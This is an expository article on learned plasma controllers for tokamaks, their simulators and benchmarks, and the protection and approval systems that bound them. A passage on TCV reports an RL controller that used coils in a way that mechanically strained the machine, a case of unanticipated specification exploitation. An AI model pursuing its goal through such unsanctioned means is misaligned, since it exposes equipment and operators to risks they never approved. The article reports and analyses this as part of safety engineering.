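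Degrave and colleagues considered using recordings of TCV's past shots to improve their controllers, but doubted that the recordings were varied enough. There may be no recordings of a new plasma shape. The main advantage of a physics simulator over a model learned from data is that it can calculate a shape nobody has made.

### Learning the simulator from past shots

Physics simulators are much less reliable for the plasma's temperature, density and rotation than for its shape. Researchers at DIII-D have therefore trained neural networks on recorded shots and used them as simulators.

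Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) had an early success with a controller for avoiding tearing instabilities. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, they used a learned model that predicts the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller adjusted the beam power and the plasma's shape. Its reward was the pressure if the likelihood of tearing, T, was below a threshold k, and k − T otherwise. With k at 0.5, a pressure of 2 gave a reward of 2 if T was 0.4, but −0.1 if T was 0.6.

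With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of its steady phase. The most cautious controller, with a threshold of 0.2, failed. It cut the beam power when an instability approached, but soon reached the minimum the team had set to keep the plasma from falling into a state that holds heat less well. The training had not included this minimum, so the controller could not cut the power further, as it had learned to do in an emergency.

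### Twenty-five models of one tokamak

Some of the researchers behind the between-shot search at DIII-D have since worked on a harder problem, controlling a whole profile, which is how a quantity such as temperature varies from the core of the plasma to its edge. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) tested a rotation controller on one DIII-D shot. The controller responded to changes in the target but never eliminated a steady error. At one point the rotation near the core jumped, and the team couldn't find out why.

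The team attributed much of the difference between simulation and reality to the measurements. Its model had learned from smooth profiles that software reconstructs after a shot, but during a shot the controller receives quick, much noisier estimates.

*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) presents controllers designed to cope with this noise. The team first trained 25 neural networks on about 16,000 DIII-D shots from more than a decade, with measurements every 20 milliseconds. Each network learned from a different random sample of the shots and predicts the plasma's next state as an average and a variance. It can simulate a whole shot when each prediction is fed back in.

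The 25 networks provide two measures of uncertainty, which add up:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their averages

Suppose half of the networks predict a rotation of 95 kilometers per second and the other half 105, each with a standard deviation of 3. The first term, 9, represents random variation that would remain with any amount of data. The second, 25, comes from disagreement between the networks, which suggests that the recordings contain too little data from these conditions. The total variance is 34, so the standard deviation is 5.8.

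For each simulated shot, the program picked one of the 25 networks at random, so the controller had to perform well with all of them. This makes the controller less likely to exploit one network's errors. But disagreement among the networks doesn't create a safe set, because the reward didn't penalize entering uncertain conditions and no rule excluded them. The networks can also all be wrong in the same way, since they learned from the same shots.

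The model's predictions get worse the further ahead it predicts. On average across 27 measures of the plasma, it explained 94% of the variation one step ahead but only 63% at 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The controllers later ran for 2.5 seconds on DIII-D, which is 125 steps. During a real shot, they can correct themselves because new measurements arrive every 20 milliseconds, but they were trained on long simulated shots in which the model's errors could build up.

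To handle the noisy measurements, the team trained another network, the converter, on about 5,000 shots that had both smooth profiles and quick estimates. The converter takes a smooth profile and generates a noisy version like the one the controller would have received live. During training, the controller received only the noisy version, while the simulation continued with the smooth one.

In simulated tests with noisy measurements, a rotation controller trained with the converter scored −405, compared with −1,032 for one trained without it. Scores closer to zero are better. For temperature, the scores were −247 with the converter and −353 without it. However, the converter also generated the noise for these tests, so they couldn't reveal errors in the converter.

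Sonker and colleagues also fed the controllers live estimates recorded during past shots. The resulting commands fell within the range produced by the converter's noise 83% of the time for rotation and 86% for temperature.

The controller also received a summary of how the shot had developed so far, because two plasmas can look alike at one moment and then behave differently. Adding the summary improved the rotation score in simulation from −383 to −299.

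One alternative would have been to use the learned model during the shot to simulate several possible commands before choosing one. Simulating enough commands to perform well took 42 milliseconds per decision. DIII-D's control system has 20 milliseconds, including 8 to 11 for measurements. The trained controller needs only 0.29 milliseconds, but it chooses each command without simulating the consequences.

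### Two shots on DIII-D

All the training took place in the learned model, with no exploration on the tokamak. The team then tested each controller on one real shot.

| | Rotation | Electron temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average target | 139.5 km/s | 1.40 keV |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 27.4 km/s | 0.72 keV |
| Error divided by target | 0.196 | 0.518 |
| Average offset | 10.1 km/s too high | 0.56 keV too high |

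The rotation controller followed its target fairly well, but under the temperature controller the electrons were on average about 40% hotter than intended. The temperature was already rising sharply when that controller took over, which made its task harder. The controller reduced the beam heating and never used the microwaves, which was at least the right response to a plasma that was too hot.

The rotation shot began with a sudden spike in the measured rotation, which Sonker and colleagues attribute largely to a measurement error. In response, the controller cut the power of some of the beams, slowed the plasma too much, and then used microwave heating to speed it up again. These changes did no reported harm, but a controller that could push the plasma closer to a limit would need a way to recognize bad readings.

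Sonker and colleagues describe the two shots as demonstrations, not as statistical evidence of an improvement. They ran no comparison shots with an older controller, so the test can't show how much the converter helped on the machine. They also acknowledge that their training didn't include sensor or actuator dropouts, which are common in real experiments. Microwave sources and beams had already caused trouble in the session with the earlier rotation controller.

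The reward penalized current and accumulated tracking errors and changes in the plasma's pressure. None of these represents a machine limit, so the controller could not learn from training where damage begins.

### A benchmark that never leaves the model

Since time on a tokamak is scarce, researchers mostly compare learning methods in simulation. Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, introduced RL4F, a public benchmark for these comparisons. They trained 25 networks on about 18,000 DIII-D shots, then replayed the recorded commands from 5,882 of those shots through the networks to generate artificial recordings. They trained twelve methods on these recordings and tested how well each controlled the same 25 networks, starting from 300 shots kept out of the training.

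The table shows the average errors of five of the methods on the benchmark's four tasks. GCIL simply learns to imitate the recorded commands.

| Method | Rotation | Density | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIL | 17.76 | 0.860 | 0.323 | 8,775 |
| MOPO | 8.66 | 0.727 | 0.193 | 5,199 |
| COMBO | 8.09 | 0.691 | 0.264 | 6,096 |
| RAMBO | 8.03 | 1.583 | 0.655 | 5,358 |
| MOBILE | 26.86 | 1.184 | 0.408 | 6,855 |

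No method was best at everything. RAMBO had the lowest error for rotation but the highest for density and temperature. Not every offline reinforcement learning method beat imitation on every task, although Bao and colleagues write that offline reinforcement learning had much lower errors across all of them. In their results, GCIL, an imitation method, did better in 13 of its 44 comparisons with offline reinforcement learning.

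The rankings also seem to depend heavily on the details of the test. For rotation in RL4F, MOPO was among the best methods and MOBILE was the worst. But when Sonker and colleagues compared 13 methods for their earlier rotation controller, MOBILE came third and MOPO second to last. That comparison used real recordings for training and only three shots for testing. A laboratory choosing a method for its own tokamak therefore has reason to be wary of either ranking.

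Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026) reported in December that the NeurIPS conference had accepted RL4F, which by then had six tasks. The benchmark lets researchers compare methods on equal terms without running them on a real machine. But the methods learn from the reference model and are then scored on it, so even a perfect score would show only that a method can control the model. The score also measures how closely the plasma follows its target, not how often it comes near a dangerous limit.

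### Predictions made before the shot

Researchers can test how well a model matches the machine by publishing or recording its predictions before a shot and comparing them with the result. This is called a predict-first experiment, and it prevents researchers from adjusting the model afterwards to fit what happened.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, did this for the ramp-down, the last part of a shot, when operators reduce the plasma's current and energy. A disruption does less harm once both are low, but the ramp-down can push the plasma toward several stability limits. They note that most disruptions in a recent high-performance campaign at JET happened during the ramp-down. Raising the plasma current at JET from 3 to 3.5 megaamperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about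 20% to about 50%.

Their model combines equations for the plasma's energy and particles with neural networks for the parts that theory predicts poorly. One network raises or lowers a formula's estimate of how long the plasma holds its heat, by at most 25%. The equations gave the model enough structure that the team could train it on just 311 ramp-downs. Only five shots in the data came close to the high-pressure conditions the team wanted to test, and their ramp-downs were incomplete.

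Reinforcement learning then found a schedule for the plasma's current, beam power and shape. The schedule was fixed before the shot, and staff programmed it into TCV by hand, so people could inspect everything the algorithm had chosen. The algorithm lost points for time, for remaining current and energy, and for crossing limits on quantities such as density. The penalty for crossing a "hard" limit was 50 times the penalty for a "soft" one. Either penalty applied only if more than 5% of the simulated variations crossed the limit, so a schedule could have a small risk of crossing a limit without being penalized.

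Two ramp-downs designed without the algorithm had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes, with 4 kilojoules of energy left. The team wanted to reach 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules before any disruption, and ran nine shots with optimized schedules. The first shot reached this goal before disrupting, but control of the plasma's shape was poor. The team spent the next two shots fixing an old software fault that had caused the poor control.

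In the fourth shot, the plasma moved vertically out of control and disrupted. The planned schedule was stable, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster. Wang and colleagues added random gap errors to the simulation and trained a new schedule. A later shot with that schedule had similar errors but did not become unstable. The researchers learned that the simulation needed these errors only after the disruption on the real machine.

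The last five shots all ended at low current and energy, but five successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Over the whole experiment, the energy left at the end was significantly lower than in earlier shots. The improvement in current was significant only without the two debugging shots, and Wang and colleagues urge caution because there were so few shots.

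The final two shots were the model's hardest test. The team raised the plasma current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes, for which it had no ramp-down data, and calculated the likely range of results in advance. Both shots ended safely. In one, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range. In the other, a heating beam lost power and a tearing instability was already present when the ramp-down began. The model included neither problem, and the plasma moved further outside the predicted range but didn't disrupt.

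These results suggest that a learned model can support a modest step beyond its data. How small that step must be depends on the machine. At JET, increasing the current by about 17% more than doubled the disruption rate. Wang and colleagues also point out that the schedules were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same fast simulation might have found similar ones.

### The first real shot is still a trial

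Training off the machine removes the worst part of trial and error, when an untrained controller issues almost random commands, and lets developers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times. Wang and colleagues needed nine real shots, which a tokamak can easily fit into a few days of experiments.

A new controller is useful because it does something different from its predecessors, so its first shot is likely to include combinations of commands that are rare or absent in the recordings. The model has to extrapolate to predict their effects, however many simulated shots the controller has completed. On TCV and DIII-D, the surprises often came from equipment around the plasma, so a better model of the plasma alone would not have prevented them. They included a minimum beam power, a faulty measurement, a gap that was slightly off, and a beam that failed.

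Damage is especially hard to learn from recordings. Operators avoid settings that they expect to break something, so even a large archive probably contains very few examples. Disruptions are much more common, and a model can learn their warning signs, but most disruptions don't cause serious damage. Suppose one shot in an archive of 16,000 melted a component, and each network was trained on 16,000 shots drawn at random from the archive with replacement. Each network's sample would have a 37% chance of leaving out that shot, so about nine of 25 networks would be trained without it.

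Even the networks trained on it might not learn what had happened. The 27 quantities in the November DIII-D model all describe the plasma, not the condition of a coil or a wall tile. On NSTX-U, the early signs of failure were in the coil's electrical measurements, so a model that predicts only the plasma could have accurately simulated the coil's last shot without giving any warning.

A controller's first shots therefore need the same precautions as any other exploration: a small step from conditions that already work, and limits that the controller cannot override. Recording predictions beforehand adds another safeguard, because measurements outside the predicted range give the team a reason to stop before the next shot, even if nothing has broken.

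## What do automatic protections stop, and what do they miss?

On the DIII-D tokamak, a program called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) contains some of the limits on learned controllers. It lets researchers run many models and controllers without building a new connection to the tokamak for each one. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026) describes PACMAN's design and five experiments that used it.

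### From a neural network to a heating beam

One of the five experiments tested a reinforcement learning controller that set the power of DIII-D's heating beams and microwaves. The controller had to follow a target for the plasma's pressure and create internal transport barriers, which are layers in the plasma that heat crosses slowly.

A command for more beam power starts with PACMAN collecting the latest measurements, such as the electron temperature across the plasma, which other programs produce from raw signals. PACMAN checks that the calculation of the plasma's shape reached an answer, that the temperatures are above zero, and that none of the data are too old. These checks catch a dead sensor or a frozen signal, but not a wrong reading that looks normal.

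If the data pass, the neural networks run. The first estimates the state of the transport barriers, and the program uses this estimate to select one of three others. The selected network outputs a requested beam power for the middle of the plasma, another for the region further out, and a microwave power. This takes 0.8 milliseconds.

DIII-D's beam system can't accept requests in this form, so the next part of PACMAN converts them into a power for each beam. The output stage then checks for conflicts. If two controllers have sent conflicting commands to the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. Otherwise it applies clamps, which keep commands between a minimum and a maximum. If the network requests 14 megawatts of beam power and the maximum is 12, PACMAN sends 12. It also clamps microwave power, gas valve voltages, the currents in some coils and the angles of the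 mirrors that aim the microwaves. Users set these limits, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), so the protection depends on whether they choose suitable values.

The command next goes to a lower-level program, which can reject a request for too much total beam power. It turns the requested power into a pattern of switching the beams on and off. Programs at the lowest level calculate the exact hardware commands, such as power supply voltages. Rothstein and colleagues compare the three levels to the people in a control room. Experimenters ask for a certain plasma, a physics operator may tell them it isn't achievable, and engineers look after the actuators. Many of PACMAN's clamps duplicate limits at the lower levels, so one wrong number doesn't necessarily let a bad command through.

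Developers sometimes train a controller to respect a known limit instead of enforcing the limit with a clamp. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2024) describes a learned magnetic controller for HL-3, a Chinese tokamak. If a coil's voltage command changes by more than a set amount, the program clamps the change, so this limit holds whatever the network does. The power supplies also allow each coil's current to cross zero only once, but the developers handled this limit with a penalty during training. The controller could therefore break the zero-crossing limit if the network learned it poorly, unless another system also enforces it.

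### When PACMAN sends no command

If a controller's input is missing or invalid, PACMAN sends no command from that controller until the input is valid again. Rothstein and colleagues chose this rule to protect the machine, but they warn that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

Another of their controllers estimates the probability of a tearing instability and can aim microwaves at the place where it would form. The controller redirects one microwave source when the probability rises above 10%, a second above 20%, and so on. If a temperature measurement fails just as the true risk climbs from 8% to 25%, PACMAN redirects nothing, and the plasma may tear even though the microwaves that could have prevented it were available. Some measurements may also be more likely to fail when the plasma is changing quickly, which is when a command matters most.

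The rule for conflicts has the same weakness. If one controller requests 4 megawatts of beam power to calm the plasma and another requests 8 to raise its pressure, PACMAN ignores both. Always choosing the lower power would not be safe either, because too little heating can also cause trouble. Seo and colleagues set a minimum beam power for this reason.

Rothstein and colleagues call their treatment of conflicts naive and suggest that one controller could set a base power while another makes small corrections. For missing data, they suggest that a later version could start a planned ramp-down. That would often be better than doing nothing, but a ramp-down can itself end in a disruption, as happened in the TCV tests.

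PACMAN is also too slow for some emergencies. Its designers aimed for a cycle of 5 to 50 milliseconds, and Nuclear News gives about 20 milliseconds as typical. A plasma that loses its vertical position can disrupt in less than a millisecond, so Rothstein and colleagues consider PACMAN unsuitable for such events. Filtering the data slows the response further. The tearing controller smooths its predictions so that one bad reading can't swing a mirror, but this also delays the response to a real warning.

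### Protection that the controller can't switch off

PACMAN's clamps run in the same program as the controllers, and researchers change that program often. They could even load new network weights for one of the models between shots in an experiment. A software fault could therefore disable a controller and its clamps together. Large machines have a separate protection system for this reason, and Degrave and colleagues recommend one for tokamaks that can't tolerate disruptions.

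Engineers at Princeton applied this separation strictly when they designed the coil protection for NSTX-U. Woolley, Titus and colleagues explain in *Digital Coil Protection System (DCPS) Algorithms for the NSTX Centerstack Upgrade* that they kept the system off the local network to prevent unauthorized changes. The control computer doesn't even signal to it that a shot is about to start. Every millisecond, the system reads the coil and plasma currents and the state of the cooling water. If a limit is about to be exceeded, it commands the power supplies to apply zero volts to the coils.

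Woolley and colleagues decided not to rely on checking a shot's settings beforehand, because real shots can depart far from the plan. Any change in the gas or heating also changes the coil currents. The problem is greater with a learned controller, because its commands depend on what it measures during the shot.

*Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of control at ITER. The normal control system runs the plasma. The interlock system protects the machine, a function engineers call investment protection. The third system protects people and handles nuclear safety. A learned controller would belong in the first layer, so the other two should still work if it made a mistake.

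Each part of the ITER plant has local interlocks, and a central interlock system steps in when a problem in one part affects others. Brans (2020), in *Advancing the ITER interlock system*, adds that operators can override the central system with corrective actions. Some responses must come within 100 microseconds, which is too fast for a person. For the most critical job, quickly draining the energy from the superconducting magnets, engineers designed wired loops that connect sensors and actuators directly, without central coordination.

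Separate computers don't help if both use the same wrong number. Karkinsky, Van Herck and colleagues, in *Integrated Supervision for Conventional and Machine-Protection Configuration Parameters at ITER*, describe how staff will change an interlock's settings. The system confirms that the change is going to the intended controller and function, and that the value is the one the operator meant. For larger sets of numbers, it compares a digital fingerprint to detect any changes on the way. These steps can catch a corrupted or misdirected limit, but not one that was wrong when somebody chose it. The paper lists an open question about which parameters pose a risk to the machine.

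### The coils on TCV

A learned controller on TCV strained the machine in a way that its developers had not known to forbid. Martin Riedmiller, one of the DeepMind researchers who worked on the TCV controllers, described the episode in a 2023 interview on the TalkRL podcast.

When the first controller worked, it kept the plasma stable for about two seconds. Staff at the Swiss Plasma Center were amazed, because they had not thought it possible. The controller had used coils meant for a different purpose, which helped to hold the plasma but also put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Riedmiller said that a person designing a conventional controller would never have used those coils, because engineers knew it was a bad idea mechanically. DeepMind's team didn't know this, so nothing in the training discouraged using them.

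The staff asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something. Riedmiller reported no damage. His team added a constraint, which he summed up as "Do not use the coils in that way", and training then produced a different strategy that also worked.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this story among 26 cases of unexpected behavior by AI systems. It says that the team removed the coils from the controller's options and retrained it. This may be the same change that Riedmiller described, but removing the coils is stricter than limiting how the controller could use them. The paper also wrongly credits Riedmiller with a remark about reinforcement learning "exploiting everything it can", which the podcast's host made and Riedmiller agreed with.

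The 2022 paper by Degrave and colleagues doesn't mention the episode. It describes controllers that command all 19 of TCV's control coils, so if the team did remove some coils, either they weren't among these 19 or the team later brought them back. The team disconnected one fast coil for the experiment with two plasmas, but the reason given in the paper is that they thought it unnecessary, with no mention of strain.

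The paper describes a similar case that appears harmless. Conventional controllers usually use separate coils to drive the plasma's current and to shape and position it, but the learned controllers sustained the current with varying combinations of both sets. This could be a milder form of what Riedmiller described, though the paper doesn't connect it with mechanical strain.

The evidence for the episode is therefore one participant's recollection. Riedmiller was in a good position to know, but he didn't say which coils were involved, how large the forces were, or whether any protection system reacted. A clamp on each coil's voltage or current would not have prevented the strain if every coil stayed within its own range.

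Staff at TCV knew about this limit, but nobody had given it to the algorithm. Once they explained it, a new rule fixed the problem. C-2U was harder because nobody fully knew its safe limits. In a case like that, engineers might need new measurements, such as readings from strain sensors on the coil supports, before they could write the rule.

Removing a coil is simple, but it also prevents harmless uses. If engineers can calculate the force on the coil, they can limit that force instead, and the controller can use the coil whenever the force is acceptable.

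### Settings that are safe only separately

Suppose a machine has two heaters, one using beams and the other microwaves, each capped at 10 units and set by its own controller. The wall tolerates 15 units in total. If each controller requests 9 units, both requests are below their caps, but the wall receives 18 units. A conflict check like PACMAN's wouldn't detect the problem either, because the commands are for different actuators.

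A cap on the total of the two requests would protect the wall without ruling out safe combinations such as 10 and 5. A program that checks both requests before they go out could enforce the cap without a new sensor.

The magnets on NSTX-U pose the same problem on a larger scale. The force between two coils is proportional to the product of their currents, so doubling both currents quadruples it. Woolley and colleagues give an example with two coils in which each of three forces is limited to 200 kilonewtons. The safe combinations of currents form a complicated shape, and separate limits on the two currents would confine the machine to a much smaller square inside it. That would rule out the strong magnetic fields that the upgrade was meant to provide.

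NSTX-U has 14 coil currents plus the plasma's own, so nobody can draw the safe region. The protection system instead calculates the force on each coil directly:

force on coil i = Iᵢ × (aᵢ₁I₁ + aᵢ₂I₂ + … + aᵢₙIₙ)

Each I is a current, and each a measures how strongly one current acts on another. The a values depend mostly on where the coils are, so engineers can work them out in advance. The same approach gives the mechanical stress at chosen points, with extra terms for temperature. According to *Impact of the Digital Coil Protection System and Plasma Shutdown Handler*, the finished system tracks about 400 forces, torques and stresses. ITER's engineers plan to run such calculations before a pulse as well, including the magnetic forces on the machine's structure.

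This works for magnets because physicists understand the forces between them very well. C-2U had more than a thousand settings, which make about 500,000 pairs, and a dangerous combination could involve more than two settings. Nobody can write a rule for every combination, so engineers have to concentrate on those whose effects they can calculate.

### When the emergency response does the damage

An emergency stop can harm the machine it is meant to protect. When NSTX-U's protection system applies zero volts to the coils, nothing controls the plasma, so it eventually disrupts. The coils also keep heating until their currents die away. As the current in one coil falls, it can temporarily increase the current in another, which increases the forces.

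Woolley and colleagues had the protection system calculate, every millisecond, the peak that each force, stress and temperature would reach if it stopped the coils immediately. The system orders the stop once any predicted peak reaches its limit. The researchers compare this to a driver who brakes early enough to avoid hitting a deer.

For the coil that makes the field running the long way round the ring, the calculation is simple:

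final temperature = present temperature + k × current²

The last term is the heat that the coil's magnetic energy will release, and k is a constant. Suppose the limit is 100 degrees and this heat would warm the coil by 12 degrees at full current. The system has to stop the coil at 88 degrees. At half the current, the heat would warm it by 3 degrees, so the coil can safely reach 97. A fixed alarm at 100 degrees would be too late in both cases, and one at 88 would stop some low-current shots unnecessarily.

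The calculation is harder for a disruption, because nobody can predict how soon after the stop it will happen. The system therefore calculates two extreme cases, one in which the plasma's current stays constant and one in which the plasma disrupts at once. Staff also programmed the normal control system to shut the plasma down automatically in an orderly way, so that the coil protection would rarely have to act.

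JET had a cruder emergency response until 2011. According to Stephen (2011), a fault sent every system the same stop signal, and each followed a fixed sequence whatever the plasma was doing. That sequence could expose parts of the wall to intense heat. When JET installed its new metal wall, engineers added responses that depended on the plasma's condition and the type of alarm.

The fastest way to end a pulse at ITER is to discharge several magnets through a bank of resistors and shut the plasma down with a separate emergency system. This puts large mechanical and thermal loads on the machine. *The ITER Interlock System* (Vergara, 2013) lists it among the cases where "the cure is worse than the disease". The magnets can survive only a limited number of fast discharges, so every unnecessary one shortens the machine's life.

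Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues designed ITER's emergency pulse termination to avoid this where possible. When a fault occurs, the system starts a countdown, during which the normal control system gently lowers the plasma's energy. If it hasn't finished when the countdown ends, the interlocks act.

There are 42 types of stop request and 32 countdowns, each of which leads to a particular protective action. A new fault can shorten a countdown but never lengthen it. Suppose a cooling fault starts a 60-second countdown, and a second fault occurs 20 seconds later, when 40 seconds remain. If the second fault requires action within 10 seconds, the countdown drops to 10, but if it allows 50 seconds, the countdown continues from 40. The program updates the countdowns every half millisecond, and two copies run in different server rooms in case one fails.

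This is a better rule than stopping immediately every time, but someone has to set 1,344 deadlines in a 42-by-32 table. A deadline that is too long can allow damage, and one that is too short can cause an unnecessary violent stop. The engineers plan to base the deadlines on hazard analyses. They have tested a prototype on a platform that imitates ITER, but it has not yet protected a real plasma.

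False alarms are also harmful when the emergency response itself does harm. If a system makes 400 checks and each has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm per shot, about 0.4% of shots will end unnecessarily. At 60 shots a day, that is roughly one every four days. Adding checks may catch more dangers, but it also causes more emergency stops.

### Wear

Most alarms react to current conditions and don't take earlier shots into account, so they can miss gradual wear. *Real time protection of the JET ITER-like wall* notes, for example, that tungsten tiles can crack from thermal fatigue, the damage caused by repeated heating and cooling.

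Suppose a tile can withstand 10,000 heatings to 400 degrees but only 1,000 to 500 degrees, and the alarm is set at 600. An algorithm finds that the plasma performs better when the tile reaches 500, which is too low to trigger the alarm. At 60 shots a day, the tile's life falls from about 167 days to 17.

A program can help by keeping a running total of how much of a tile's lifetime has been used. It would add 1/10,000 for each shot at 400 degrees and 1/1,000 for each shot at 500, and warn the staff well before the total reached 1. Individual tiles differ, so staff would still need to inspect them to check the estimated lifetime. In the requirements for NSTX-U's coil protection, PPPL, the Princeton laboratory that runs the machine, likewise warned that both the history of the magnet currents and their values at any one moment could damage some components.

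A part can also wear out early because of a hidden flaw, as the failed coil on NSTX-U probably did. Woolley and colleagues designed their system to enforce limits on coils in good condition, and left faults inside a coil to other equipment. A defective coil could therefore fail while every calculated force and temperature was acceptable. A rule that compared the failed coil's resistance and inductance from shot to shot might have caught the problem without new sensors.

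### Drift

A limit that is right when engineers set it can be wrong a year later because the hardware has changed. Suppose a wall starts at 100 degrees, each unit of heating adds 50 degrees, and the wall must not exceed 600. Engineers can then set the automatic limit at 10 units. If deposits later build up in the cooling channels and each unit adds 60 degrees instead, the limit should drop to about 8.3 units. If it stays at 10, the system will still allow enough heating to bring the wall to 700 degrees.

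A temperature sensor on the wall would reveal the change, which a rule about heating power alone can't detect. With a sensor, staff can also run a regular test at low power. If the wall used to reach 350 degrees at 5 units and now reaches 400, they know the old cap is unsafe before anyone uses full power.

NSTX-U's protection system can make this kind of error because it estimates the temperatures inside the coils rather than measuring them. It bases these estimates on the currents, the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, and earlier tests of how much water flows through each coil. Separate switches detect blockages, but a small loss of flow might not trip them, and the estimate would then be too low.

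Data from old shots can help staff review protection limits. Before NSTX-U started, its engineers ran the new protection algorithms on shots from the original NSTX, which led them to re-examine some of the limits, according to *Preparing Plasma Control and Digital Coil Protection for NSTX-U*. On DIII-D, researchers have developed a machine learning system to predict changes in the hardware between shots, according to NukeWorker's *New ML framework predicts shifts between shots at DIII-D* (2026).

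### Faulty sensors

Every automatic protection depends on its sensors. Suppose the wall is at 620 degrees, the limit is 600, and the sensor reads 40 degrees too low. The protection system receives a reading of 580 and does nothing. The reading would also pass checks like PACMAN's, because it is recent and above zero.

With three sensors, the system can use the middle reading. If the sensors show 580, 618 and 623 degrees, the middle reading is 618 and the alarm sounds. With two sensors, the operators could see that the readings disagreed but not which was wrong. They could still trust the higher reading, but this would cause more false alarms.

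Extra sensors help less if the same fault can affect all of them. Three cameras looking through one dirty window may all read too low. Cameras can also read too high. On JET, dust deposits in part of the vessel often showed up as hot spots on the protection cameras. It is therefore more useful to compare a camera with a different kind of measurement, such as the heat carried away by the cooling water, than to add another camera.

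Woolley and colleagues chose not to measure the forces and stresses on NSTX-U's coils directly, because that would have taken a great many sensors, which are expensive and noisy and can fail. Calculating the stresses from the currents needs far fewer measurements. But if a coil support works loose, the calculation will still give the stress for an intact support, and only a sensor or an inspection can reveal the fault.

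## Who approves a trial, and how well does approval work?

Automatic protections cover only the dangers that engineers thought of and could measure. A person who knows the machine may notice others, so fusion laboratories have long required staff to approve experiments in advance. Many of these procedures predate learning algorithms, but an algorithm's proposals still have to go through the same control room.

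### From proposal to shot on NSTX-U

Gerhardt's *Experimental Proposals for NSTX-U* sets out the laboratory's procedure for approving experiments on NSTX-U. An experiment started as a written proposal that listed the machine conditions, the plasma and the measurements it needed. Physicists working on the same topic usually reviewed a draft. A run coordinator then called an open meeting where anyone could write a concern on a form. A review board decided what the proposer had to do about each concern, and the run coordinator approved the proposal once the reviewers had signed it. Disputes could go to the project or program director. The head of experimental operations had to ensure that the experiment would not exceed any machine limit, and authorized it for a particular day.

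Gerhardt (2014), in *XP Approval and Execution on NSTX-U*, explains that new control algorithms had a separate kind of proposal, which staff used to test whether an upgraded controller worked at all, typically in two to four hours of machine time. Trying to improve the plasma with that controller was a different experiment. The first shots of a learned controller would fit well under the first kind of proposal.

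On the day of the experiment, three people shared the decisions. The session leader, almost always the author of the proposal, judged how the experiment was going and chose what to do next. The physics operator programmed the shot at the session leader's request. The chief operating engineer (COE) ran the machine, enforced its limits, was responsible for the safety of people and equipment, and decided when the crew could take the shot. The session leader, who most wanted the result, therefore couldn't fire the machine. Gerhardt reminded the physicists that the engineer needed to work without distraction or interference. A training course by Camp (2015), *COE and Machine Operations*, included "Stubborn COE" as a topic, which suggests that the arrangement caused some friction.

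The engineer's day began at 7 a.m. Staff tested the coils' insulation at high voltage and compared the results with the usual values. They then ran two shots without plasma, one at half coil current and one at full. After a standard reference plasma, the engineer handed over to the physicists, usually between 8 and 8:30.

Reviewers mostly scrutinized the plan, which let the session leader change settings from shot to shot. Others then had only minutes to check the new settings. If a learning algorithm chose the settings, nobody would know them beforehand, so reviewers would have to approve the range it may search and the conditions for stopping. A review of the plan also could not reveal a hardware fault like the one in the coil that failed in 2016.

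### Seeing the settings

In JET's early years, the session leader calculated most settings by hand and passed them on verbally or on handwritten forms. According to *The JET Level-1 Software*, many people then entered them into separate programs. The engineer in charge could not see many of the settings and relied on colleagues to say that everything was ready.

The first central program let the session leader enter up to 500 settings on a computer and store them for later use. By the late 1990s, its successor handled nearly 10,000. With the settings in one place, staff could also check their combined effect before a pulse. *Operational challenges for long pulses on JET-ILW* (King, Lerche and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check. For every pulse, JET predicted how much the programmed current would heat the main magnet coils. The pulse could start only if the cooling system could get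 the coolant cold enough to stay below 70 degrees Celsius throughout.

Another check limited the amount of hydrogen in JET's vessel and beam systems, because it could explode if air leaked in. Real-time controllers opened some of the gas valves during the pulse, so nobody knew in advance how much gas they would use. Belonohy explains that the estimate before each pulse assumed the worst case, with those valves fully open. Staff could approve a learned controller in the same way, by checking the worst it could do within its clamps. This works for a simple total such as gas, but it is much harder for a plasma, because the worst sequence of commands may not be the one with the largest values.

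JET's operating instructions also let a team submit a form asking to exceed a soft limit, but the team could not get permission to exceed a hard limit. Session leaders needed a license. The first license, for plasma currents below 2 megaamperes, took more than a year and about 21 practice shifts to earn, while operators of a small tokamak can complete their training in weeks.

When there are thousands of settings, operators need to see which ones have changed. SPIDER, a test facility for ITER's heating beams, has been running since 2018. Its first tools didn't show what had changed since the previous pulse or let operators compare a new set of settings with an old one. Cruz, Luchetta and colleagues (2022) write in *The SPIDER Pulse Plant Configuration Environment* that staff had to check every setting in turn, which was "tedious and error prone". They designed a new system to solve this and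 to automate some of the checks against safety limits.

At one second each, 10,000 settings take almost three hours to read. If a proposal changes only 12 of them, an operator can spend ten seconds on each change and finish in two minutes. But a list of changes omits any existing setting that should have been changed and wasn't. This problem occurred repeatedly during JET's longest pulses.

### Sixty seconds at JET

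In autumn 2023, shortly before JET closed permanently, a team wanted to heat a plasma for 60 seconds instead of the usual 10 or so. JET had last done this in 1991, and its control and protection systems had changed greatly since then. King and colleagues describe how the team got permission and what went wrong.

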